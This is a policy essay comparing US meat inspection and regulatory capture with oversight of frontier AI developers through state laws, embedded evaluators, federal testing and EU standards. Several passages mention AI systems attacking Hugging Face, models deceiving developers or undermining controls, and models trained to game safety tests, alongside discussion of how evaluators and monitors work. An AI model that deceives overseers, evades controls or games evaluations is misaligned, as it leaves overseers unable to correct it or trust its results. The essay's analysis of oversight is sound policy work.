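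The first serious test of this power involved Supreme Beef Processors, a Dallas company that ground beef. The limit for ground beef was *Salmonella* in 7.5% of samples. Nearly half of the samples in the company's first set tested positive, and it failed two more sets. When FSIS moved to withdraw its inspectors, the company sued, and the National Meat Association, a trade group, joined the case on its side. In *Supreme Beef Processors v. USDA* (2001), a federal appeals court ruled for the company. The law allowed USDA to act against meat prepared in insanitary conditions, but a grinder buys its beef from slaughterhouses, and the beef may already contain *Salmonella* when it arrives. A failed test therefore did not prove that the grinder's plant was dirty. The judges also accepted that *Salmonella* does not in itself make raw meat adulterated, because normal cooking kills it.

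FSIS could still test and use a failure as a reason to inspect a plant more closely, but it could no longer close a plant for failing the tests alone. Some members of Congress tried to restore that power, but their bill, known as Kevin's Law after a two-year-old who died of an *E. coli* infection in 2001, never passed.

In August 2024 FSIS proposed to treat raw chicken and turkey as adulterated if they contained at least ten *Salmonella* cells per gram and any detectable amount of the types most likely to make people seriously ill. The rule would have barred plants from selling such meat, wherever the bacteria came from. The chicken industry objected to the cost and disputed FSIS's legal authority. In April 2025, under the new administration, FSIS withdrew the proposal, citing commenters' concerns. It started again in January 2026 with a public meeting to gather ideas on performance standards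 and other options, which the California Poultry Federation's *USDA Launches Next Phase of Salmonella Effort* advertised to its members. A month later Mindy Brashears, the under secretary, told turkey producers that *Salmonella* remained a top priority and that the agency needed better metrics and sampling, according to FSIS's *Constituent Update* (2026).

### A pilot in thirty plants

HACCP left government inspectors at their stations on the line. In 1997 FSIS began a pilot to see whether company employees could take over part of the inspectors' work there too. It exempted 20 chicken plants, five turkey plants and five hog plants from the usual rules. Employees in these plants removed sick animals, trimmed off contamination and pulled out diseased carcasses before a government inspector saw them. The plants could also exceed the normal line speed limits.

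The inspectors' union sued, and in 2000 a federal appeals court agreed that the law required government employees to inspect carcasses themselves, not just watch company employees do it. FSIS responded by putting an inspector back on each line to look at every carcass after the company's sorters had finished, and the court accepted that arrangement in 2002.

FSIS concluded that the pilot plants protected the public at least as well as traditional ones, but two government watchdogs raised doubts about the hog plants. In 2013 USDA's inspector general reported that three of the pilot's five hog plants were among the ten with the most violations in the country. This does not prove that they were dirtier, because large plants that are inspected frequently will collect more violations. The same year the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned that five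 volunteer plants could not represent an industry of about 600 hog plants.

FSIS changed poultry inspection first, making the pilot's approach a permanent option for chicken and turkey plants in 2014. It had proposed to let chicken lines run at 175 birds a minute, but kept the limit at 140 after objections about worker safety. However, the 20 chicken plants from the pilot received waivers to continue at 175, according to FSIS's *Maximum Line Speed Rates for Young Chicken and Turkey Establishments* (2026). The National Chicken Council, the industry's trade association, petitioned in 2017 for other plants to be allowed to do the same. FSIS refused to lift the limit for all plants, but in 2018 it began to offer waivers to individual plants that met certain criteria.

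A contractor compared plants running above 140 birds a minute under those waivers with slower plants in 2018 and 2019 and found no significant increase in *Salmonella*. In March 2020 FSIS stopped taking waiver applications because it had enough data to write a new rule. After a union lawsuit, it also required the faster plants to submit worker safety data, which was used in a study published in January 2025. In February 2026 FSIS cited both studies when it proposed a limit of 175 birds a minute for every chicken plant on the new system, which would give an inspector at the end of the line about a third of a second per bird at full speed.

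### The limit of 1,106 hogs an hour

FSIS created the hog version in October 2019 through a rule called *Modernization of Swine Slaughter Inspection*. Plants that opt in supply their own sorters, and at most three government inspectors stand on each line. Up to two more check sanitation, records and the treatment of live animals elsewhere in the plant, work that FSIS considers more useful for food safety. The rule also removed the limit of 1,106 hogs an hour for these plants and let each set its own speed as long as it maintained "process control", meaning that its procedures kept faeces and dangerous bacteria off the meat.

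The same rule removed the *Salmonella* standard for hog carcasses at all plants. FSIS had stopped testing against it in 2011, because a national survey had found the bacteria on so few carcasses that testing no longer seemed worth the money. Plants now had to test for microbes themselves, usually once per 1,000 carcasses, under their own sampling plans.

FSIS expected the new system to save the industry about $88 million a year through greater efficiency, against recurring costs of $23 million. It valued the expected reduction in *Salmonella* illness at $9 million a year, but the estimate ranged from a gain of $25 million to a loss of $6 million. By these estimates, companies would benefit most, while public health would probably improve slightly but might worsen.

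Rosa DeLauro, a Democrat on the House subcommittee that funds USDA, called the rule "all about corporate profit", while the National Pork Producers Council said it suited "a 21st-century industry", as DTN's *New Pork Inspection Rule* (2019) reported. The United Food and Commercial Workers union (UFCW), which represents many slaughterhouse workers, sued within days. The union noted in its complaint that meatpacking workers already suffered injuries and illnesses at more than twice the rate for private business as a whole, according to Insurance Journal (2019). USDA expected the rule to let plants raise production by 12.5%.

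On 31 March 2021 a federal judge in Minnesota struck down the removal of the speed limit. FSIS had asked the public to comment on worker safety and then refused to consider the comments, saying it had no authority over the subject. The judge noted that FSIS had previously said it could take workers into account even though it could not regulate their safety, and that it had not explained why it changed its position. The 2019 rule itself required plants to attest each year that they had a programme to monitor working conditions. The judge delayed the order for 90 days to give the agency and the plants time to adjust, according to FSIS's *Special Alert* (2021), and the old limit returned on 30 June.

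The judge ruled on procedure and did not find that faster lines injure people. The ruling left the rest of the system in place, including the company sorters and the smaller number of inspectors. Three non-profit groups challenged the rule in a separate case and lost, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump-Era Rule for Faster Pork Inspection Given Green Light* (2022).

### Waivers for six plants

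The Biden administration let the ruling take effect, but in November 2021 it announced a trial under which hog plants on the new system could apply to run faster while researchers studied the effects on workers. Six plants received waivers between March and August 2022, with limits from 1,206 to 1,450 hogs an hour. By 2024 the six plants slaughtered about 19% of the country's market hogs.

The trial took a long time to produce useful results. FSIS (2026) acknowledges that the first data were too limited to show how speed affected workers, and the agency changed the terms of the waivers in February 2024 to collect better measurements. By then some plants had been running at the higher speeds for almost two years. FSIS released the study in January 2025. In five of the six plants, the higher speed reduced the risk of musculoskeletal disorders (injuries such as carpal tunnel syndrome) or made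 no difference, but the risk rose in the sixth.

The researchers found that a worker's risk depended more on piece rate, the number of hog parts one person handles per minute, than on line speed. Suppose four workers share a task done once per hog. At 1,106 hogs an hour, each worker handles 4.6 hogs a minute. At 1,450, each handles 6.0, but adding a fifth worker would lower that to 4.8, and a sixth would lower it to 4.0. A fast line with enough workers can therefore be easier on them than a slower line with too few.

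This is good evidence that a speed limit is a crude way to protect workers, but weaker evidence that removing the limit is safe. The plants volunteered, chose their own speeds and knew that researchers were watching. They also needed three years without an OSHA citation to qualify. Companies like these may well add staff when they speed up, but the proposed rule would not require others to do so. The work can also be dangerous even if speed adds little risk. In the parallel poultry study, 81% of workers across all the plants were at increased risk of these injuries, although workers on faster lines did not report pain more often, according to DTN's *USDA Allows Faster Processing Speeds* (2025).

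The waivers were due to expire in January 2025. USDA extended them twice that year, the second time while it wrote a permanent rule. It also stopped requiring the faster plants to report worker safety data, as Food Dive noted. By this time the companies treated the higher speeds as normal. The National Pork Producers Council (NPPC, 2025) thanked USDA for saving some farmers from "an additional loss of nearly $10 a head". Farmers now stood to lose money if the temporary trial ended, which is how lock-in usually begins.

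### The 2026 rules

In February 2026 FSIS proposed to abolish the line speed limit of 1,106 hogs per hour for all hog plants on the new system and to raise the limits for poultry. It also proposed to drop the annual attestations on worker safety for both. The attestations had little effect, since FSIS passed them to OSHA without evaluating them.

FSIS now argues that it has no duty to consider workers. It relies on *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), in which the Supreme Court held that an agency reviewing a railway did not have to study the environmental effects of other projects that it did not regulate. FSIS reads this as overruling a Minnesota judge's 2021 decision on line speeds, which is a bold reading because *Seven County* concerned an environmental law and the judge had applied the general law on how agencies make rules. As a fallback, FSIS cites the worker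 study to argue that speed limits do not prevent injuries.

The proposals do not appear to have become final. On 7 May, FSIS (2026) was reviewing the 76,243 comments it had received, 4,437 of which were unique. At the end of that month, Bloomberg Government's *USDA Line Speed Plan Tests Guardrails of Worker Safety Agency* (2026) still described the higher speeds as a proposal that would put more pressure on OSHA. The six hog plants can keep their speeds in the meantime, but would lose them if FSIS abandoned the rule.

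FSIS did finalize a different rule on 21 May, ending the routine cutting of lymph nodes and feeling of organs in all hog slaughterhouses from 20 July. FSIS's *Visual Post-Mortem Inspection in Swine Slaughter Establishments* (2026) reasons that few hogs are diseased enough to condemn, that inspectors can see the signs of disease without cutting, and that handling can spread bacteria between carcasses. Inspectors may still cut when they need to, and the rule does not affect line speeds, according to The National Provisioner's *FSIS final rule shifts swine post-mortem inspection to a primarily visual model* (2026).

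According to FSIS estimates summarised in PolicyRisk's *USDA Tells Pig Inspectors*, the 17 plants on the new system could employ three to five fewer sorters on each of their 31 lines, which would save the companies between $7.4 million and $14.7 million a year at the pay FSIS assumes. In 2019 FSIS had said it needed more information before making this work optional, and had offered waivers to plants willing to supply data. Even so, the visual inspection rule is a poor example of regulatory capture, because the European Union made visual inspection the norm for pigs in 2014, after its food safety agency advised that cutting and feeling carcasses did more to spread bacteria than to find disease.

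### Has food safety held up?

The industry argues that faster lines have been tried for a long time without causing harm. The Meat Institute's *USDA FSIS Line Speed Rules will Improve Affordability of Pork and Poultry* (2026) points out that government inspectors still see every live animal and every carcass, and can slow or stop any line. It argues that packers will invest more once they know the rules are permanent, which will help farmers and lower prices. FSIS estimates the net benefit of the hog rule at $253 million a year, nearly all of it to the industry, so shoppers would gain only to the extent that packers passed the savings on.

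FSIS supports the safety claim with two sets of figures from the six plants. The first compares how often inspectors recorded violations at those plants and at large plants under traditional inspection. The results for general sanitation follow.

| Period | Speed limit at the six plants (hogs per hour) | Violation rate, six plants | Violation rate, traditional plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 to June 2021 | None | 0.31% | 5.94% |
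| July 2021 until each waiver began in 2022 | 1,106 | No figure given | No figure given |
| From the waivers to February 2025 | 1,206 to 1,450 | 0.73% | 5.86% |

The six plants did far better in both periods, and did as well or better on most of the other regulations that FSIS compared. No one expects a faster line to be cleaner, so a gap this large must come mainly from other differences, such as newer buildings, better management or the way inspectors spend their time under each system. Isolating the effect of speed requires comparing the same plants at faster and slower speeds. They ran under the old limit for at least eight months between the court's order and the first waivers, but FSIS left those months out of its comparison.

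The six plants also found *Salmonella* on an average of 1.63% of the chilled carcasses they sampled, almost the same as the 1.66% in the national survey of 2010–2011. This is somewhat reassuring, and the sampling would probably have exposed a serious failure. However, the companies took the samples themselves, and the benchmark was more than a decade old.

In the Safe Food Coalition's *Comments on Proposed Rule* (2026), consumer groups and the UFCW argue that "process control" is too vague for an inspector to enforce against a company that loses money every minute the line is stopped. Without a *Salmonella* standard for pork, FSIS has no comparable data from across the industry and could not tell whether faster plants were getting worse. The groups also quote FSIS's 2012 prediction that faster poultry lines would raise *Salmonella* rates unless plants compensated with other measures. One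 inspector reported in 2018 that lines usually ran so fast that "it is impossible to see anything on the carcass".

The coalition's evidence on illness is weaker. Pork's share of *Salmonella* illnesses rose from 9.3% to 11.7% in a decade, but a share can rise because other foods became safer, and most hogs went through plants that never ran above the old limit. The complaint about missing data is harder to answer. FSIS would no longer require plants to share their *Salmonella* results or have a clean record with OSHA as conditions of running faster. It says the ordinary testing rules and its inspectors' checks are enough, yet the evidence for the permanent rule comes from plants that had to meet the stricter conditions.

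### Was this capture?

Carpenter and Moss's test for regulatory capture begins with a stated public interest. Here, Congress stated that interest in statutes that require USDA to keep adulterated meat off the market and OSHA to protect workers.

Industry action is also easy to show, and all of it was open and legal. The Meat Institute says it has supported changes to the line speed rules "through four Administrations", the chicken council petitioned for faster lines, and a trade group joined Supreme Beef in court. Intent is less clear, because companies that want to sell more pork may sincerely believe that faster lines are safe. It is also uncertain how far their lobbying caused the changes. FSIS had its own reason to make them, since it wanted to free its inspectors for other work, and it sometimes disappointed the industry, as when it kept the poultry limit at 140 birds per minute in 2014.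 But the waivers under both parties suggest the industry could usually expect to get part of what it wanted.

The weakest part of the case for capture is the claim that policy moved away from the public interest. Policy has clearly moved towards the industry, but no one has shown that faster lines made pork or chicken more dangerous, and the best study of workers found that line speed alone had little effect on them. The 1996 switch to HACCP does not qualify as capture either, because scientists and consumer groups also wanted it.

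*Salmonella* enforcement comes closer to capture. *Supreme Beef* removed the government's power to close a plant for repeatedly failing *Salmonella* tests, and Congress did not restore it. FSIS later concluded that its existing approach to poultry was not reducing illness and proposed a binding rule, but withdrew it without a replacement after strong industry opposition. In doing so, the agency moved away from the public interest as it had defined it. Calling this capture would still require evidence that the industry's opposition changed the decision, rather than a new administration's general dislike of regulation or honest doubts about the law.

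## Who inspects frontier AI, and who writes the standards?

A hog slaughterhouse on the new inspection system still has government inspectors in the building while it runs, but no American law puts a government inspector inside a frontier AI developer. Developers write their own safety plans, which a few states have begun to make them publish and follow. Outside evaluators have started to work on site at two companies, but only by invitation. In the European Union, private standards bodies are writing much of the technical detail behind the AI Act of 2024, and many of the drafters work for companies that the act regulates.

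### What three states require

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, places its main duties on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Such a company must publish a safety framework in which it sets out what catastrophic risks it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. Before releasing a new frontier model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. It may black out trade secrets if it describes what it removed and why.

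A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if people are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

California defines a reportable incident narrowly. Most categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. In 2026 OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which "shook the AI field" according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A similar attack that injured nobody might not be reportable unless it also involved that kind of deception.

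New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same revenue threshold. It also requires a published framework, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state has already opened registration for covered companies.

Illinois is the only state that requires large developers to have an independent audit every year. The requirement starts in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law that contains it, SB 315, is otherwise similar in outline to New York's and takes effect on the same day.

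The fines are small for companies this large. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. A public finding that a company broke its own safety promises would probably hurt it more.

### Safety frameworks and HACCP plans

The closest equivalent to a safety framework in the meat industry is a plant's HACCP plan. The two systems compare as follows.

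| | Meat plant under HACCP | Frontier AI developer under the state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the plan? | The plant | The developer |
| Who checks it? | FSIS inspectors, in the plant | State officials, mostly from documents; in Illinois, also a private auditor from 2028 |
| Who can stop production? | An inspector can stop a line; FSIS can withdraw its inspectors and so close the plant | Nobody, under these laws |
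| What follows a failure? | The plant corrects the process and holds back the affected meat; FSIS can take further action | The developer reports serious incidents; the state can seek a fine |

The resemblance is strongest in the first row. California law now requires a developer to follow its own framework, which used to be a voluntary promise, but the state does not set the limits in it. Suppose a framework says that the company will not release a model that gives a novice "significant" help in making a dangerous virus. If the company's own tests showed such help and it released the model anyway, the attorney general could sue, but could not object that the limit should have been "any" help. The company could also relax the limit later if it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

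A meat plant can also revise its plan, but it has less freedom than an AI developer because FSIS can find the plan inadequate, for example if the plant keeps producing adulterated meat while following it. After *Supreme Beef*, the agency could still act on dirty conditions that its own inspectors saw, whereas California's officials see mainly what a developer sends them.

Recovering from a failure is also harder in AI. A plant can hold back a batch of pork or recall it from shops. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers, but it cannot recall the model once it has published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) or someone has stolen them.

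FSIS handed companies work that government employees used to do, whereas the states gave themselves a limited role where no public official had had one. The state laws are therefore hard to call capture under Carpenter and Moss's test, which requires a shift away from the public interest. But developers did lobby over the laws, which could be weaker as a result.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

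Until 2026, outside evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, explains the weakness of this approach in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Some of the worst failures could happen while a company is using a model internally, before release, and many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. The Hugging Face attack arose early in development, so tests of the final version could not have caught it. The argument for HACCP's checks throughout production was much the same.

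In September 2026 Anthropic promised to bring independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised the same. Both companies also joined a White House accord whose signatories pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. On 15 October Anthropic announced that the first team had started work there (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team comes from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models.

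Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can demand redactions in categories the two sides agreed on beforehand, and it decides whether a given fact falls into one. Dmytro Syzov (2026), writing on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, lists customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture as examples. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

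The first large test of these terms was METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. But it also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. That is a commercial reason, but it is also a safety reason if, as Anthropic's chief executive has publicly argued, the industry is already moving too fast.

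Elected officials could not see the redacted material either. In November Liam Byrne, chair of a House of Commons committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. The company's head for the UK and Ireland replied on 4 December that it could not provide the unredacted report or the missing information, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026). Meat plants also have trade secrets, but they have to show FSIS their safety records.

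METR has nonetheless criticised its host, Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report's argument that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR agreed with that conclusion, mainly because of evidence that had appeared since the report, but found that the report did not support it. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with badly framed questions, and its summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the next report, from August, accepted that the risk was low, but METR thought the models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

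The public and private versions of the August report also differed. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the public version described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. It stated that this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a factor above 2 was plausible. Readers of the public version could not know how close the estimate was to 2 until METR described it.

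OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors:

- Apollo Research has six people at the company for four months. They are investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.
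- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, is spending six weeks on the company's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models, reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

The most detailed terms are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI approves the individual Transluce staff members involved and decides on each request for more access. It sees the report before publication and can ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally, although those are the models outsiders know least about. But Transluce takes no payment, controls the text of its report, and will publish which requests OpenAI refused. The full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce warns that its access is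 not comparable to an employee's.

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI may not demand a redaction just because a finding is unflattering, and Apollo can disclose when OpenAI declines to confirm something. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo calls the right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication.

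Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained to NPR that only two of the four teams seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the internal messaging system, where staff discuss problems. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

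This is still progress from a year earlier, when the contract terms in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required assessors to get the company's written approval before publishing anything. Mowshowitz similarly welcomes the programme but insists that it falls short of what Altman promised.

Anthropic has compared its evaluators to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. The comparison makes the evaluators' position look stronger than it is, because a bank cannot send its examiners home. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has no authority that Anthropic could not revoke, too few staff, and too many personal ties to the industry to count as independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of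 those employees. Its criticism of the two risk reports is evidence that these ties have not silenced it. The objection about authority still stands, because METR can publish an alarming conclusion but cannot make Anthropic act on it.

### Testing for the US government

The federal government has tried to get access to models before release, also by agreement. A presidential order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement.

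Events that month cast doubt on how voluntary the framework was. On 12 June the Commerce Department used its export control powers to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New … Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

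The US federal government can therefore stop a frontier model, though its power to do so comes from export law and not from the state safety laws. This gives it as much leverage over Anthropic as FSIS has over a slaughterhouse. But FSIS has to publish its rules, invite comments and give reasons, which allowed a judge in 2021 to find fault with its removal of the line speed limit. There is no published standard for when the government will hold back a model, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company passed because its model was safe or because the company was well connected. They also cannot apply the test for capture, which starts from a stated public interest.

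### Who writes the EU's technical standards?

The AI Act sets general requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. They must, for instance, manage risks properly and use suitable data. The detail comes from harmonised standards, which are European technical standards. A product that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. The EU has regulated toys and machinery this way since the 1980s.

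The European Commission, the EU's executive, set out the process in a reply to the European Ombudsman. The Commission first asks a recognised standards body to write a standard. For the AI Act it asked CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the text, which then goes to a public enquiry and a vote by the national members. The Commission reviews the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The standard has legal effect only after this publication. Member states and the European Parliament can still object.

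A company can ignore a harmonised standard and prove by other means that it complies with the law, but following the standard is much easier. For most high-risk systems, the company can then assess its own compliance. This arrangement goes further than HACCP in one way, because an industry that helps write the standard also helps decide what every firm checks when it inspects itself.

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, searched social media and other online sources for people who said they took part. Its report *Bias baked in* identified 143. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society. Over half of the company representatives worked for European firms, but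 a few multinationals had several people each, including Microsoft, IBM and Huawei with four each.

The number of representatives a company has matters because the committee works by consensus. A multinational can join the national body of each country where it has an office, and so appear in several delegations. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory of hearing people from seven countries voice very similar opinions before realising that "they all have the same line manager". Drafting often begins with an open call for contributions, which also favours companies that already have an internal policy to submit.

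The European Commission disputes that industry dominates the membership, though its account has changed. In January 2025, the Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) acknowledged that industry made up the majority of participants and called this "a functional feature" of technical standards. It also put the membership at more than 200, which means Corporate Europe Observatory had identified at most about 70% of the members. In its later reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

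Both counts could be correct. If the 24 consultants in the first count described themselves as independent in the second, the company share of the 143 would fall to 38%, leaving everyone else in the majority. Consultants do not have to declare publicly who pays them, so neither count establishes how many people speak for industry. The questionnaire results are on a platform that only members and some officials can open.

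In a brief reply that the Commission attached to its answer, the standards bodies say their rules restrict working documents to participating organisations. They also cite the public enquiry, a website for the committee and a newsletter on inclusiveness with about 500 subscribers, and describe these efforts as "beyond what was customary for other standards". The trade union confederation ETUC edits the newsletter and leads the committee's group on inclusiveness. An association of small businesses chairs the working group responsible for risk management, and consumer representatives sit in every group. The EU pays part of these organisations' costs.

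### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions but cannot overrule them. She opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. In her letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she put 13 questions to the Commission and asked to inspect a list of JTC 21's members and their employers.

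The Commission had told the campaigners that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it. Anjinho's main legal point was that this position was "difficult to reconcile" with EU court rulings that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the Commission must monitor their development in detail.

The inquiry's clearest result is that the Commission gave ground on this point. In its reply, it "fully recognises" key responsibilities before, during and after the drafting. Seven of its officials follow the committee's work as observers, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found several problems. The Commission also showed that it does not simply approve whatever industry writes when it refused to accept an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for one of the act's requirements. That standard covers risk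 to the organisation that uses it, whereas the act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights.

The Commission conceded almost nothing on openness. It argued that drafts and minutes are not yet law, so the public has no overriding claim to see them, and that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. It had no record of the experts' affiliations. It also refused to apply the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest, because those rules would bar AI companies from taking part. This is a good argument against excluding companies, but it does not explain why the public should not know which experts work for them.

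### The code of practice for general-purpose models

JTC 21's standards mainly cover high-risk uses of AI. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published on 10 July 2025, matters more for the models that frontier developers build. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties it covers have been legally binding since August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

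The code was drafted differently from the standards. The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to write it, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society commented on successive drafts. Developers of general-purpose models also had separate workshops with the drafters. Critics, including Corporate Europe Observatory, objected to this privileged access, which the Commission justified on the grounds that these companies would have to carry out the code. Still, company employees did not write the code, and anyone could compare the published drafts to see what had changed.

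Developers of the most powerful models must, if they sign the EU's code of practice, write a safety framework and send the AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it. They must assess four dangers in particular: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

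The developer still writes the plan, as in California, but the Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. Of the systems described here, the European one is, on paper, the closest to meat inspection, although the Commission's enforcement powers are only a few months old.

### Do only the developers know enough?

The usual defence of these arrangements is that nobody else could do the work. The Commission says that turning the AI Act into specifications takes "highly technical profiles and industry expertise". OpenAI wrote in 2025 that some tests need infrastructure and skills that are not commonly available outside the major AI companies. The case for HACCP rested partly on the same argument.

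The defence is partly right, but OpenAI's own example shows its limits. Before the company released the weights of its gpt-oss model in 2025, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible, to find out what an attacker might achieve. It asked outsiders to review the methods and results rather than repeat the expensive experiment, and it changed the experiment in response to some of their recommendations. METR likewise found the miscounted survey answer at Anthropic by reading the evidence. Outsiders may be unable to run every test, but if they can see the data, they can often tell when a company has run one badly or claimed too much for it. Developers' expertise is a reason to have them help design the tests, but it hardly justifies letting them decide what the checkers may read.

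A more serious difficulty is that the developers may not know enough either. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because no settled method exists for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies report good scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. A meat plant's limits are easier to check because microbiologists agree on how to find *Salmonella* on a carcass, and a second laboratory can repeat the test. When the first Illinois audits take place in 2028, an auditor should be able to establish whether a developer ran the tests in its framework, but it will be much harder to establish whether passing them means that the model is safe.

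Frontier AI regulation has the same basic division of labour as slaughterhouse regulation, in which the company chooses its own limits, collects most of the evidence and has to keep to the plan it wrote. It also has the weakness that FSIS ran into, since a company can follow a bad plan faithfully. The American state laws have no equivalent of the slaughterhouse inspector whom the company cannot dismiss, or of the power to stop the slaughter line.

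Anthropic has promised to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. An AI company may want evaluators to reassure its customers, which is why the largest meatpackers accepted inspectors in 1906. Such evaluators could still be useful, but Congress put the meat inspectors on the government's payroll and banned the sale of uninspected meat.

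## Who do meat labelling laws serve?

FSIS inspects meat and approves its labels. Federal law bans meat labels that are "false or misleading in any particular". The ban protects shoppers, as well as farmers who pay for better conditions and would lose sales to rivals that merely claim them. But meat producers can gain from labelling law at the public's expense when a regulator accepts their claims too easily, as critics say FSIS does with "humanely raised". They can also gain when legislators restrict what competitors may call their products, as the European Union did in 2026 with plant-based food.

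### Approving claims from paperwork

A company must get FSIS's approval before it uses a label that describes how its animals lived. According to FSIS (2024), a company that wants to use "cage free" must submit a written account of how it ensures that the animals live that way, a signed description of their conditions, and an explanation of how it keeps their meat separate from other meat. Agency staff compare these documents with the label. They do not inspect the farm, because FSIS has authority over slaughterhouses and processing plants but not over farms.

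Neither Congress nor FSIS has defined "humanely raised". Each company writes its own definition and publishes it on the label or a website. One of FSIS's model labels, for "humanely raised" chicken breasts, defines the phrase as "fed all vegetarian diet with no animal by products". A shopper would learn nothing from this about how much space the birds had or how they died. Chickens are also omnivores, so a vegetarian diet may not be good for them.

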